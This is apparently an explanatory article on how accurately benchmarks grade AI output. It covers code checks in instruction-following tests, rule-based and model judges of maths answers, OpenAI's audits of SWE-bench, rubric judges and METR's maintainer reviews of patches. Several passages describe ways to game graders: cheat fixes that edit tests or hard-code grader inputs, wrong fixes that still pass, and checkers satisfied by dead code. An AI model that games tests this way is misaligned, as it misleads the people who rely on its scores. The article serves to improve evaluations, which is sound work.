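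The 2.41 points correspond to 13 of the 541 prompts. Zhou and colleagues don't report how many of the 13 were false rejections that the loose rule corrected and how many were false acceptances it introduced, so neither score is clearly more accurate. The loose rule raised the prompt-level score of PaLM 2 S, the weaker model in their test, by 3.88 points, which slightly narrowed its gap to GPT-4.

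A difference of two points mattered little when GPT-4 failed almost a quarter of the prompts. By 2025, GPT-5 had reached 95.9% (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*). That score leaves about 22 apparent failures, so ten false rejections would account for nearly half of them.

*Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) compared 19 similar checks with labels that people assigned without seeing the program's result. This exposed a bug in one check, which had counted the marker that opens a block of code as a title. After a fix, 18 of the 19 checks agreed with the labels on every response. The other check required a response to name at least two sources, and it wrongly rejected three of 15 responses. Recognising a source takes some understanding of the text, which may be why this check did worse than those that only count. Each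 check was tested on only 15 to 31 responses, and a check that makes no errors on 15 responses could still have an error rate of up to about 18%.

A check that is accurate in one language can also fail in another. Written Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so a program that splits text at spaces may count a whole paragraph as one word. It would then accept almost any text when checking a maximum length and reject almost any text when checking a minimum. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (Xiao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses separate checks for English and Chinese. Its length check counts words in English and characters in Chinese.

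### Rules and language models as checkers of maths answers

Many maths benchmarks compare a final answer with a key. Either a program with hand-written rules or a language model can decide whether the two are equivalent. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on 8,000 answers. GPT-4o labelled the answers, and its labels agreed closely with human ones on a sample of 1,000 (a kappa of 0.93, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

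When the rules accepted an answer, it was correct more than 99% of the time. But they rejected 14% of the correct answers on average, and up to 22% on a harder set of problems. Rules miss any equivalence that nobody wrote down, such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes".

Language models tend to make the opposite mistake. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of checking errors and found that rules for matching answers mostly reject too much, while models that judge answers mostly accept too much. They cite one direct comparison on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems:

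| Checker | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 10.4% | 0% |
| Language model | 16.2% | 33.6% |

The rules were better on both counts, but a stronger language model can reverse this result. *xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used a test set in which people had checked every label. On maths questions, the best of six rule-based tools was 86.7% accurate, compared with 95.8% for GPT-4o. A model with only 0.5 billion parameters reached 94.6% after training for this task, while PandaLM, an older judge model, scored 14.5%. Readers can therefore infer little about a checker's accuracy from its type unless the designers also name the program or model.

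The *xVerify* test may be unusually hard for rule-based checks, because it includes answers that the researchers rewrote in varied formats. It may also favour GPT-4o, which produced the first two rounds of labels. An accuracy figure also combines false rejections and false acceptances, which affect a gate differently.

The same correct answer can pass one rule-based program and fail another. In an example from *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), the right answer is a list of four pairs of numbers, and a model draws a box around each pair. One program rejects the answer and two others accept it. The paper's model judge, OpenAI's o3, accepts it too, but o3 also gives credit for some answers that contain only part of the correct set.

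Designers can combine the two kinds of checker by having the language model review only the answers that the rules reject, because the rules are nearly always right when they accept an answer. Huang and colleagues found that this combination recognised about three percentage points more of the correct answers than rules alone, and that more than 98% of the answers it accepted were still correct.

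### Why false rejections matter more for strong models

A checker with a constant error rate can cause most of a strong model's recorded failures. Suppose it rejects 10.4% of correct answers and never accepts a wrong one. If a model answers 70% of questions correctly, about a fifth of its rejected answers are correct. If a model answers 95% correctly, about two thirds of its rejected answers are correct, because it makes few real mistakes.

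A benchmark's code checks can become less accurate as models improve, even if the code never changes. Huang and colleagues found that rule-based checks rejected a larger share of the correct answers from stronger models, partly because only those models solved the problems with complicated answers.

### OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench

SWE-bench Verified gives a model a description of a problem in an open-source Python project and tests the model's fix. The model can't see the tests and gets credit only if its code passes all of them. The tests come from the fix that the project's developers accepted, so they were written to confirm that particular solution. Three engineers reviewed each of the 500 problems before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

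A later audit found many faults that this review had missed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. It reports material issues in 59.4% of them, meaning faults in the tests or the description that made a problem extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. These fell into three groups:

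- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests insisted on details of the solution that the description didn't mention. One test for the project pylint imports a function called "get_annotation", so a working fix that gives the function another name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One description from the project sympy covers a single fault, but the tests also require fixes for two others.
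- The remaining 5.1% had other issues.

In July 2026, OpenAI published a second audit, of the benchmark it had recommended as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. The two audits selected and reviewed problems differently:

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
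|---|---|---|
| Size of the set | 500 | 731 (public part) |
| Problems under close review | 138 that o3 didn't consistently solve | 286 that an automated filter flagged |
| Reviewers | At least six engineers per problem, and a second team to confirm issues | Five engineers per task; separately, AI agents with a researcher's final judgement |
| Faulty problems | About 82 | 249 according to the engineers, 200 according to the agent review |
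| Share of the whole set | 16.4% | 34.1% and 27.4% |

The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to all of SWE-bench Verified, because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing, and faulty tests are a common reason for such failures. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the full set, which is a minimum because the audit didn't cover 362 of the problems. If no model could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, only slightly above the best model's 80.9% at the time. The SWE-Bench Pro percentages count unflagged tasks as sound, so they would also be higher if the filter missed any faulty ones.

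Models can still pass some faulty tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it knew the name from the project's release notes. Solving such a problem depends on what the model has already seen. The top-scoring model on SWE-Bench Pro passed 80.3% of the tasks. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

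Some of those passes may come from weak tests. The engineers who reviewed SWE-Bench Pro judged that tests accepting incomplete fixes were the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review.

### Finding false acceptances

An audit that starts with a model's failures will find mostly false rejections, because when a weak test accepts bad code, the problem looks solved and nobody investigates it. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that looked for false acceptances by writing fixes for SWE-bench Verified known to be wrong. A wrong fix passed the tests on 18.4% of the sampled problems at the first attempt, and on 28.5% when repeated attempts were allowed. These figures show how often someone can defeat the tests on purpose. Wrong fixes from a model trying to solve the problem may pass less often.

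Adding tests catches more bad code but can also reject good code. Gupta and Joshi report that increasing the number of tests in HumanEval, an older programming benchmark, by a factor of 80 lowered models' pass rates by as much as 28.9%. In another benchmark, MBPP, about half of the programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones were acceptable.

Some checkers wrongly accept work because they test for a sign of good work instead of the work itself. *Veritas* (2026), which audited the checkers of six benchmarks, describes one that searches a data-analysis script for five text patterns, all of which can appear in a single line of code that never runs. Another checker ignores genes that an agent wrongly reports, so an agent could list far too many genes without losing points.

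Reviewers can also mistake deliberate choices for faults. For one group of 82 tasks, an AI auditor made 715 criticisms that pointed to real code, but an independent check refuted all but 158. Most of the refuted criticisms concerned intended behaviour or exaggerated a fault's severity. Auditors should therefore define what counts as an issue and run example solutions to confirm each one.

### Testing a checker before release

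Designers can find many faults in advance by grading control responses, whose correct scores they already know. In ExpertCrowd-SWE, Vrdoljak and colleagues use six kinds:

| Control response | Required result | What a different result reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | Full marks on every criterion | A check that may be impossible to pass |
| Untouched project | Zero on every criterion | Points for doing nothing |
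| Change that only adds a comment | Zero on every criterion | Points for making any edit |
| Different valid solution | Pass | A check that fits only the reference |
| Lazy solution | Low score | Tests that cover too little |
| Deliberate cheat | Fail | A check that a trick can satisfy |

The first three are required for all 100 tasks. The other three exist for only some tasks: 35 have a different valid solution, 42 have a lazy one and 30 have a cheat. The cheats edit the project's tests, switch off the feature under test or write code that works only for the inputs the grader uses.

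The pylint problem shows why it matters to run the tests on a different valid solution. The reference solution passes because it defines "get_annotation", and the untouched project fails because it doesn't. Both results are correct, so neither reveals the fault. A valid solution with another function name would have exposed it by failing.

Testing a single alternative can still miss a fault in the checker. If a checker rejects 20% of valid approaches, one randomly chosen alternative has an 80% chance of passing, and designers would need to test 14 for a 95% chance of finding the fault. For answers that are easy to rewrite automatically, such as numbers or JSON, designers can use Xin's method to produce thousands of alternatives.

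Independent solutions can also reveal a fault in a benchmark when nobody knows the right answer in advance. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) recommends investigating the benchmark if several separately written programs agree with each other but not with its answer. The paper reports 28 checker defects in one set of software tasks, including 24 that caused false rejections and two that caused false acceptances. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the model. The true number of false acceptances may be higher, because people usually don't investigate a pass as they would a surprising failure.

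Xiao and colleagues keep a task only if a language model's sample response passes all of its checks. This removes contradictory instructions, such as a request for five paragraphs in fewer than four words. But it also removes tasks that the sample model can't do, which makes the benchmark easier. It also doesn't detect checks that pass responses they should fail.

These tests are especially useful when a language model writes the checks. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which 61.9% of the checks a model wrote to repair weak benchmarks were defective and rejected the reference solution. Grading that solution once would have caught them. Checks for mathematical counterexamples did much better in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), where Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a separate program for each theorem. One of the researchers reviewed 177 answers from the models under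 test. The programs had accepted 101 answers, of which 99 were valid, and rejected 76, of which 74 were invalid.

A review of real responses can find errors that no control response anticipated, but designers have to convert its results carefully to get the false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts. In the counterexample study, about 2% of the accepted answers were wrong. The false acceptance rate also depends on how many answers the checker accepts overall. Suppose a strong model submits 1,000 answers and the checker accepts 900. If the shares from the study hold, about 18 of the accepted answers and 97 of the rejected ones are wrong, so the checker has accepted about 16% of the wrong answers.

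## How accurate rubric judgements are

Suppose a judge wrongly fails one of the hospital's summaries on its dosage warning. The judge may have misapplied a sound criterion by overlooking a warning that is there. Or it may have correctly applied a criterion that requires something patients don't need, such as the dose per kilogram of body weight. A more accurate judge would find the overlooked warning, but it would also enforce the unnecessary requirement more reliably.

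### How often judges misapply a sound criterion

In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) introduced RuVerBench, a set of 2,458 yes/no decisions with human labels. In 1,615 of these, the judge decides whether a research report meets a criterion. In the other 843, it decides whether a coding agent met one, and has to read the full record of the agent's messages and actions. Two groups of people labelled every case separately and agreed on 90.4%. The researchers settled the rest by rechecking the evidence.

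The scores are *balanced accuracy*, the average of two shares: how many of the met criteria the judge accepts and how many of the unmet ones it rejects. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading here. The coding agents met 698 of the 843 criteria, so a judge that always answered yes would be right 83% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%. These are some of the results for the 18 judges:

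| Judge | Research reports | Coding-agent records |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2% | 84.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.4% | 83.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |
| Human annotators, average | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The best judge of research reports did as well as the average annotator. The human figures are probably too high, because the final labels came from the same annotators, so any mistake that both groups made was counted as correct.

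Accuracy also depended on the kind of criterion. Every judge except Llama 3.1 8B scored at least 91.7% on criteria about the format of research reports. On criteria about reasoning, GPT-5.4 scored 86.4% and Gemini scored 95.7%. In the coding records, criteria about tool use were among the hardest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 86.0% on whether the agent did what the user asked, but 72.1% on whether it used its tools as required. The coding figures for each category are rough because the four categories contain only 145 unmet criteria in total. In a category with 36 unmet criteria, wrongly accepting one lowers the score by 1.4 points.

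Length is probably one reason the coding records were harder to judge. They average 49,400 tokens, compared with 7,100 for the research reports, and the evidence for one criterion may be scattered across dozens of steps. But the tasks also differ in other ways, and Peng and colleagues don't report accuracy by length within either group. The hospital's 150-word summaries are far shorter than both.

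### Strict judges and lenient judges

Peng and colleagues found that judges commonly make two mistakes. The first is accepting partial evidence as complete. One criterion required all the information in a report to come from 2019 to 2023, and Gemini accepted the report because of its stated time frame, although it also used older evidence. The second is adding requirements of their own. Claude Opus 4.7 rejected an answer that described the right software filter because it didn't explicitly call the filter a necessary safeguard.

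Judges make false acceptances when they accept partial evidence and false rejections when they add requirements. The same judge can err in different directions on different material. GPT-5.4 was too strict with coding records but often too lenient with research reports. Balanced accuracy doesn't show the direction of the errors, because a judge that scores 95% could reject anywhere from none to 10% of the good responses. Anyone who plans to use a judge for a pass/fail gate therefore needs its false acceptance and false rejection rates separately.

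Telling the judge to be strict does not reliably help. On a sample of the coding records, an instruction to accept only explicit and complete evidence raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2.

Asking about one criterion at a time helps more. When Peng and colleagues put four or five criteria about a coding record into one request, every judge they tested lost accuracy, and GLM-5.1 lost 35 points with five. The effect on research reports was small and mixed. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found a clear effect on shorter texts as well. GPT-4.1 reached 82.2% balanced accuracy when it judged each criterion separately and 70.4% when it judged the whole list at once. The drawback is that a rubric with ten criteria then takes ten requests.

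### Yes/no verdicts and numeric scales

A judge can return a grade instead of a yes or no, and several studies have compared the two. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) had judges mark each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, and compared their verdicts with those of nine experts. Agreement, measured by the F1 score averaged over the possible verdicts, was between 0.53 and 0.57, where 1 is perfect. When the researchers counted "partially satisfied" as a failure, agreement rose to between 0.72 and 0.76.

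This comparison overstates the advantage of yes/no verdicts. Merging two of the three verdicts removes every disagreement between them, so agreement would rise even if the judge were no better at assessing responses. The comparison does show that much of the disagreement was about how to treat partial success.

Rao and Callison-Burch tested yes/no and graded criteria on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. Gemini 3 Flash matched the reference label 87% of the time on the one yes/no criterion, factual accuracy. On four graded criteria, such as helpfulness and naturalness, it matched exactly only 38% to 58% of the time but came within one step 85% to 93% of the time. Because the test had only one yes/no criterion, it can't separate the effect of the format from that of the question, and Rao and Callison-Burch warn against ranking the formats on this evidence.

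A judge that is usually within one step of the correct grade is accurate enough for a weighted score but much too inaccurate for a gate. Suppose the hospital has a judge grade kindness from 1 to 5 and awards 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 for the five grades. If kindness has a weight of 0.2, an error of one step changes the total by 0.05. If the hospital instead rejects every summary graded below 4, the same error can turn a full score into zero.

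When designers want grades, short scales seem to work best. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared panels of 12 people and six models. The two panels agreed with each other most on a scale from 0 to 5 and least on a scale from 0 to 10. Agreement within each panel was high on every scale, so consistent grades from several models don't show that people would give the same grades. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), a five-point scale was modestly more reliable than a three-point one for most criteria, but a seven-point scale was not consistently better than a five-point one. More detailed criteria also made the judge less sensitive to how its prompt was worded.

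Benchmark designers sometimes convert grades into passes and failures. Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, had GPT-4o-mini score compliance from 1 to 10 and set the pass mark at half. Agreement between its verdicts and those of two human experts was 0.82 and 0.83, compared with 0.94 between the experts themselves. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, so a current judge would probably match the experts more closely.

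### What repeated runs and panels can correct

A judge's overall score changes little from run to run. Peng and colleagues estimated standard deviations of 0.25 to 1.08 points for six judges on the coding records. But a judge can make the same mistakes in every run, and repeating the question doesn't correct them.

Taking a majority vote over up to nine runs added about one point at most on research reports. On coding records it added up to 4.5 points, mostly within the first three to five votes. One judge, GPT-OSS-120B, did 3.6 points worse with nine votes than with one. It was usually right on 80% of the coding criteria and usually wrong on the other 20%. On that 20%, a single run was correct 10.5% of the time and a vote of five only 4.4%, because the wrong runs outvoted the occasional correct one.

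A panel of different models has a better chance of correcting such errors, if the models make different ones. Three of the strongest judges in RuVerBench (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) did. Their errors overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding records. However, a simple majority vote doesn't make good use of this. Pan, Lin and colleagues collected 506 difficult decisions, had people label them, and gave them to four judges:

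| Situation | Share of verdicts that were right |
|---|---|
| All four judges agree | 96.6% |
| Judges disagree, majority vote | 69.5% |
| Judges disagree, best single judge (o3) | 79.9% |
| Judges disagree, two further models review the arguments and must agree | 85.4% |

When the judges disagreed, the hospital would have done better to trust the best judge than to count votes. Rao and Callison-Burch also found that a panel can be worse than its best member. Gemini 3 Flash alone gave the exact reference label 60.4% of the time, compared with 57.1% for a panel that added two weaker models. Panels are therefore more useful for finding doubtful cases, which a person can then review, than for deciding them. If four good judges agree, the verdict is probably right.

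Judges also differ in how lenient they are, which affects pass/fail results more than rankings. In *GIM*, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) had five judges score answers to 820 problems from 53 combinations of model and settings. The most and least lenient judges differed by up to 8.2 points, but the judges' rankings were almost identical, with an average correlation of 0.996. Rao and Callison-Burch found a larger gap on ResearcherBench, where OpenAI's research agent scored 62.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and 77.1% with Gemini 3 Flash. The two judges ranked the three agents in the same order, although they agreed on only 78.5% of the criteria. With a pass mark of 70%, OpenAI's agent would have failed under Claude and passed under Gemini. Stable rankings are also weak evidence that judges will agree on a gate, which is a pass mark for a single criterion.

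### When the rubric asks for the wrong thing

The studies so far took the criteria as given. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, kept the judge the same and changed the rubric, which separates the two sources of error. Their benchmark has 1,147 pairs of responses, and the judge must pick the one that people preferred. Experts wrote a rubric for each request without seeing the responses. The judges then chose with no rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, or with the experts' rubric:

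| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Experts' rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Guessing would give 50%. Some judges scored below that because the researchers selected difficult pairs, including many in which the worse response was longer or better formatted, so the low scores don't represent everyday accuracy. The difference between the last two columns is more informative because only the rubric changed. Across seven judges, the experts' rubrics added between 22 and 28 percentage points.

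For one request, the judge applied two rubrics correctly and reached opposite results. The user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" and gave no interest rate. The experts' rubric requires the response to ask for the missing rate. The model's rubric checks the arithmetic, so a response that invents a rate of 3% passes and one that asks for the rate fails.

Zhang and colleagues also compared generated criteria with those written by experts. Five methods for generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the experts' criteria, and between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria matched nothing in the experts' lists. Some of the unmatched criteria may be reasonable, but they are often a distraction. Sampling more rubrics didn't help GPT-4o-mini, which scored 48.0% with four and 46.8% with 32. Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4% with just two randomly chosen expert criteria, compared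 with 58.0% with a full rubric of its own.

The gap was widest on safety, where designers are especially likely to want gates. With one method, Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly on 25.3% of the safety pairs using its own rubrics and on 91.3% using the experts'. That 66-point difference is too large to be chance, even though the benchmark has only about 80 safety pairs. The models' own rubrics often left out the requirement to refuse.

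Even with the experts' rubrics, the judges chose wrongly at least about 15% of the time. Some of those pairs are close calls. In others, the judge recognised that a response had failed an essential criterion but chose it anyway. For example, one rubric required complete code that the user could paste in. The judge noted that response B didn't provide this, but let B's better explanation outweigh the failure. Designers can prevent this by asking the judge only whether each response meets each criterion and having a program apply the gate.

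### Finding faults in a rubric

Experts' rubrics have faults too. Aich and colleagues describe nine kinds, including vague wording, missing requirements, duplicate criteria and criteria that a response can satisfy with padding, such as a demand for at least ten advantages. To test whether a designer could detect these faults, they damaged 60 expert rubrics in known ways. They applied each of eight kinds of fault to half of the criteria in every rubric, and also to a quarter and three quarters of the criteria in 15 of them, producing 720 damaged rubrics.

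They then calculated 17 measures for each rubric, such as how essential its criteria seemed and how much they overlapped. A simple statistical classifier used the changes in these measures to identify the kind of fault, and it was right 75.0% of the time for rubrics with half of their criteria damaged. Claude Opus 4.8, which was given each rubric and asked to name the fault, was right 56.7% of the time.

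The comparison favours the classifier, which used the difference between each damaged rubric and its clean original, while Claude was given only one version and also had to recognise undamaged rubrics. A designer who had a clean original wouldn't need the classifier. Claude correctly cleared only 18% of the undamaged rubrics, so a designer who followed its advice would often change a rubric that had nothing wrong with it. Claude also missed all 60 cases in which a criterion required the judge to verify a fact but gave no source or reference value.

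The ninth fault, bad weighting, is the most closely related to the choice of gates. Aich and colleagues compared the weights in the original rubrics with a panel's ratings of how essential each criterion was. They couldn't score 12 rubrics because the panel rated every criterion the same. In 10 of the other 48, the criteria with more weight tended to be the less essential ones. Reading the criteria doesn't reveal this fault. When they moved weight away from the essential criteria without changing the wording, 16 of the 17 measures stayed the same.

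The finding of 10 in 48 is weak evidence at best, because the panel was simulated. GPT-5.5 generated five expert profiles for each task and voted as each of them, so the votes are not independent opinions. The rubric writers may also have understood the tasks better than GPT-5.5 did. On average, the weights agreed only slightly with the panel (a correlation of 0.195), so some of the negative results could be due to chance. Like the study's figures for failure score retention, this result does not account for any gates.

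### Which judged criteria could be gates

Before a judged criterion becomes a gate, a person who knows the task should confirm that failing it really makes the response unacceptable, because the results from RubricBench show that models often choose the wrong requirements. The judge must also apply it accurately enough. The evidence supports different roles for different criteria:

| What the judge must decide | Evidence | Suitable role |
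|---|---|---|
| Whether a report has a required format or section | At least 91.7% for 17 of 18 judges in RuVerBench | Gate, if false rejections are rare in a trial |
| Whether a report contains a required fact or number | 90% to 94% for the four best judges of research reports | Gate with a tested judge |
| Whether the reasoning in a report is sound | 82% to 96% for 17 of 18 judges in RuVerBench | Points, or a gate if a person reviews disputes |
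| Whether an agent used its tools correctly in a long record | 59% to 90% | Points, or a code check on the log |
| Whether tone or general quality is good enough | 83% to 87% for GPT-OSS-120B in *RubricEval* | Points |
| Whether a grade reaches a threshold | Exact grade 38% to 58% of the time in the test by Rao and Callison-Burch | Points |

The figures for tone and general quality come from cases on which judges had disagreed, so they understate everyday accuracy. They are also uncertain because models supplied most of the labels. People who checked 160 of the labels for Pan, Lin and colleagues agreed with 85.0% of them. RuVerBench can't provide better figures for tone and general quality because Peng and colleagues removed criteria that depend on personal preference. Its high scores apply only to criteria that are already clear.

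The hospital could therefore have a judge gate the dosage warning, even if the model may reword it. Kindness should earn points rather than be a gate. If a cruel summary is unacceptable, the hospital could gate a narrower criterion, such as whether the summary blames the patient for the illness, and test the judge on summaries that do and don't. A program should still check the word limit, because Gemini 3 Flash recognised only 14% of the responses that were too long in the test by Rao and Callison-Burch.

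Adding a second judge to a gate can reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. Suppose each judge wrongly rejects 8% of good summaries and wrongly accepts 8% of bad ones, and both are wrong on 16% of the summaries that at least one gets wrong. If a summary fails only when both judges reject it, false rejections drop to about 2%, but false acceptances rise to about 14%. If one rejection is enough to fail it, false acceptances drop to about 2% and false rejections rise to about 14%. For the dosage warning, where a wrong pass could harm a patient, the hospital should let either judge block a summary and have a person check the blocked ones. In a benchmark that compares models, it may be better to require both rejections, so that fewer good responses score zero.

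### Whether better judges will solve the problem

Judges are improving quickly, so a criterion that is unsuitable for a gate today may be suitable next year. On the hard cases in *RubricEval*, GPT-4o scored 56.0%, GPT-5.1 scored 72.3% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.0%. The newest judges in RuVerBench date from April and May 2026, and stronger models have come out since. On research reports, the human labels may already be too inconsistent to measure much further progress in judges.

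Progress has been uneven, though. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.7% on the hard cases in *RubricEval*, by Pan, Lin and colleagues, about the same as the older GPT-4o. On coding-agent records, even the best judge in RuVerBench fell more than 10 points short of a perfect score.

Better judges have also done little so far to close the gap between model-written and expert rubrics, and a model that applies criteria almost perfectly can still choose the wrong ones. In RubricBench, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3 Pro differed by 14 points when each used rubrics it had written itself, but even Gemini 3 Pro gained another 22 points when it used the experts' rubrics.

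If a long-running benchmark replaces its judge with a stricter one, a model's score can fall even though its responses haven't changed. Patel and colleagues estimate each judge's leniency and subtract it, which works for averages of many scores. This correction can't recover a score that a gate has set to zero, so designers who change a gate's judge need to grade the old responses again.

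## The same outputs scored in two ways

Researchers can change a model's score without changing its responses by replacing the judge, changing what they check, or combining the results differently. When they score the same responses both ways, any difference must come from the scoring. The best evidence of this kind is about software, where researchers can compare automated tests with the decisions of project maintainers.

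### Passing the tests and being ready to use

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the two ways of scoring in its August 2025 *Research Update*, using 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' developers had needed an average of 1.3 hours per task. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the same tasks without seeing the tests the developers had written for their own solutions.

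The agent passed all the tests in 38% of its runs, with a margin of error of 19 points either way. METR staff then reviewed one randomly chosen run for each of 15 tasks and asked whether the project could merge the change without substantial extra work. None of the 15 was good enough, although four had passed the tests. The reviewers looked for five kinds of fault:

| Fault | 11 changes that failed the tests | 4 changes that passed the tests |
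|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other code quality problems | 64% | 50% |

The two groups differ greatly only in the first row, which is what the tests were meant to measure. Passing them was therefore a fairly good sign that the code worked, but a weak sign of whether it met the other four requirements. For example, the agent wrote a function that cuts text without splitting an emoji. The function passed the developers' thorough tests, but the agent wrote too few tests for it, documented it poorly, made formatting errors and did not use an existing function that did part of the job.

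The review itself required a change to meet all five criteria. If each criterion had instead counted for a fifth of the score, the changes that passed the tests would have averaged about 0.35 and the others about 0.17. The score of zero also doesn't show how close some changes were to passing the review. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix the emoji function and an average of 26 minutes to fix the four changes that passed the tests, about a third of the time the whole task took a developer. These are rough guesses by METR's staff, not by the developers.

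Four changes are too few to show that passing work is never mergeable. If half of all passing changes were mergeable, a random sample of four would still include none about 6% of the time. Both projects also have very high standards for tests and documentation, which many smaller projects don't share.

### Four maintainers and 296 patches

In March 2026, METR published a larger study in which four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 patches, or sets of code changes, from five models. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. METR told them to ignore missing tests, so one of the most common faults found in the earlier study didn't count against a patch.

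A patch counted as accepted only if it passed the benchmark's tests and a maintainer would merge it. The maintainer's decision was a second gate, so it could only lower the pass rate or leave it unchanged. In the study, it lowered the rate by an average of 34.9 percentage points.

Some of that drop comes from the reviewers' inconsistency. METR also gave them 47 patches by human developers that the projects had already merged, and the reviewers accepted only 68% of these. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a rate of 34% counts as 50%. The average gap between the test pass rate and the maintainers' adjusted acceptance rate was still 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7.

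Dividing by 0.68 gives the right answer if the maintainers sometimes reject good patches but never accept bad ones. If they also accept 10% of bad patches, correcting for both kinds of error gives (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10), or about 41%, for the model with the 34% rate, and the true gap is wider than METR's estimate. But the maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches and accepted them more readily, which would make the estimated gap too wide.

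Objections to small details in nearly finished patches don't explain most of the gap. To test this, METR asked the maintainers how far each patch had come towards one they could merge, and counted more than 80% progress as a pass. The unadjusted gap shrank from 34.9 points to 23.8. But about 85% of the human patches met this easier standard too, so after adjustment the models' scores were again only about half of their test scores.

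METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. To check this, maintainers reviewed 31 such patches from 27 issues and found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one issue. METR hadn't chosen these patches at random, and even a random sample of 27 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%. OpenAI's audit of faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified is another reason to suspect that 1 in 27 is too low. A higher rate would narrow the gap, because maintainers would accept more of the patches that failed the tests.

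The change of standard also affected how the models compared. METR estimated each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time:

| Model | Time horizon according to the tests | Time horizon according to the maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
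| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |

GPT-5 drops from second place to a tie for last. METR found its code quality, which the tests don't measure, substantially weaker than that of Anthropic's models. The exact order is uncertain because the tasks in SWE-bench Verified cover a narrow range of lengths and METR had to extrapolate. The large drop for the newer models is much better supported.

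The adjusted gap also varied by project, from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so the difference could come from the project's standards or from that maintainer's strictness. A benchmark that relies on a single expert to decide what counts as a blocker has the same problem.

The newest of the five models is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so current models may write code that maintainers accept more often. The evidence on the trend is weak. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but among models that led the field when they came out, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

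The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the patch after reading the maintainer's comments. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models couldn't write mergeable code. The study shows that someone who reads a test score of 60% as "resolves 60% of issues" will overestimate how much of the work is ready to use.

### Full credit and partial credit on the same runs

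METR compared two standards that check different things, whereas the ExpertCrowd-SWE results allow a comparison that keeps the same checks and changes only how they are combined. The benchmark combines weighted criteria with blockers, which cap the score, and 14 of its 100 tasks also have gates, which carry no weight.

Vrdoljak and colleagues ran seven models about five times on each task, for a total of 3,495 scored runs. The last column below adds back the points that each model lost to caps and gates:

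| Model | Runs with full credit | Published score | Points lost to caps and gates | Score without caps and gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 26.6% | 67.3 | 3.7 | 71.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.4% | 63.7 | 2.9 | 66.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 8.6% | 46.5 | 2.4 | 48.9 |
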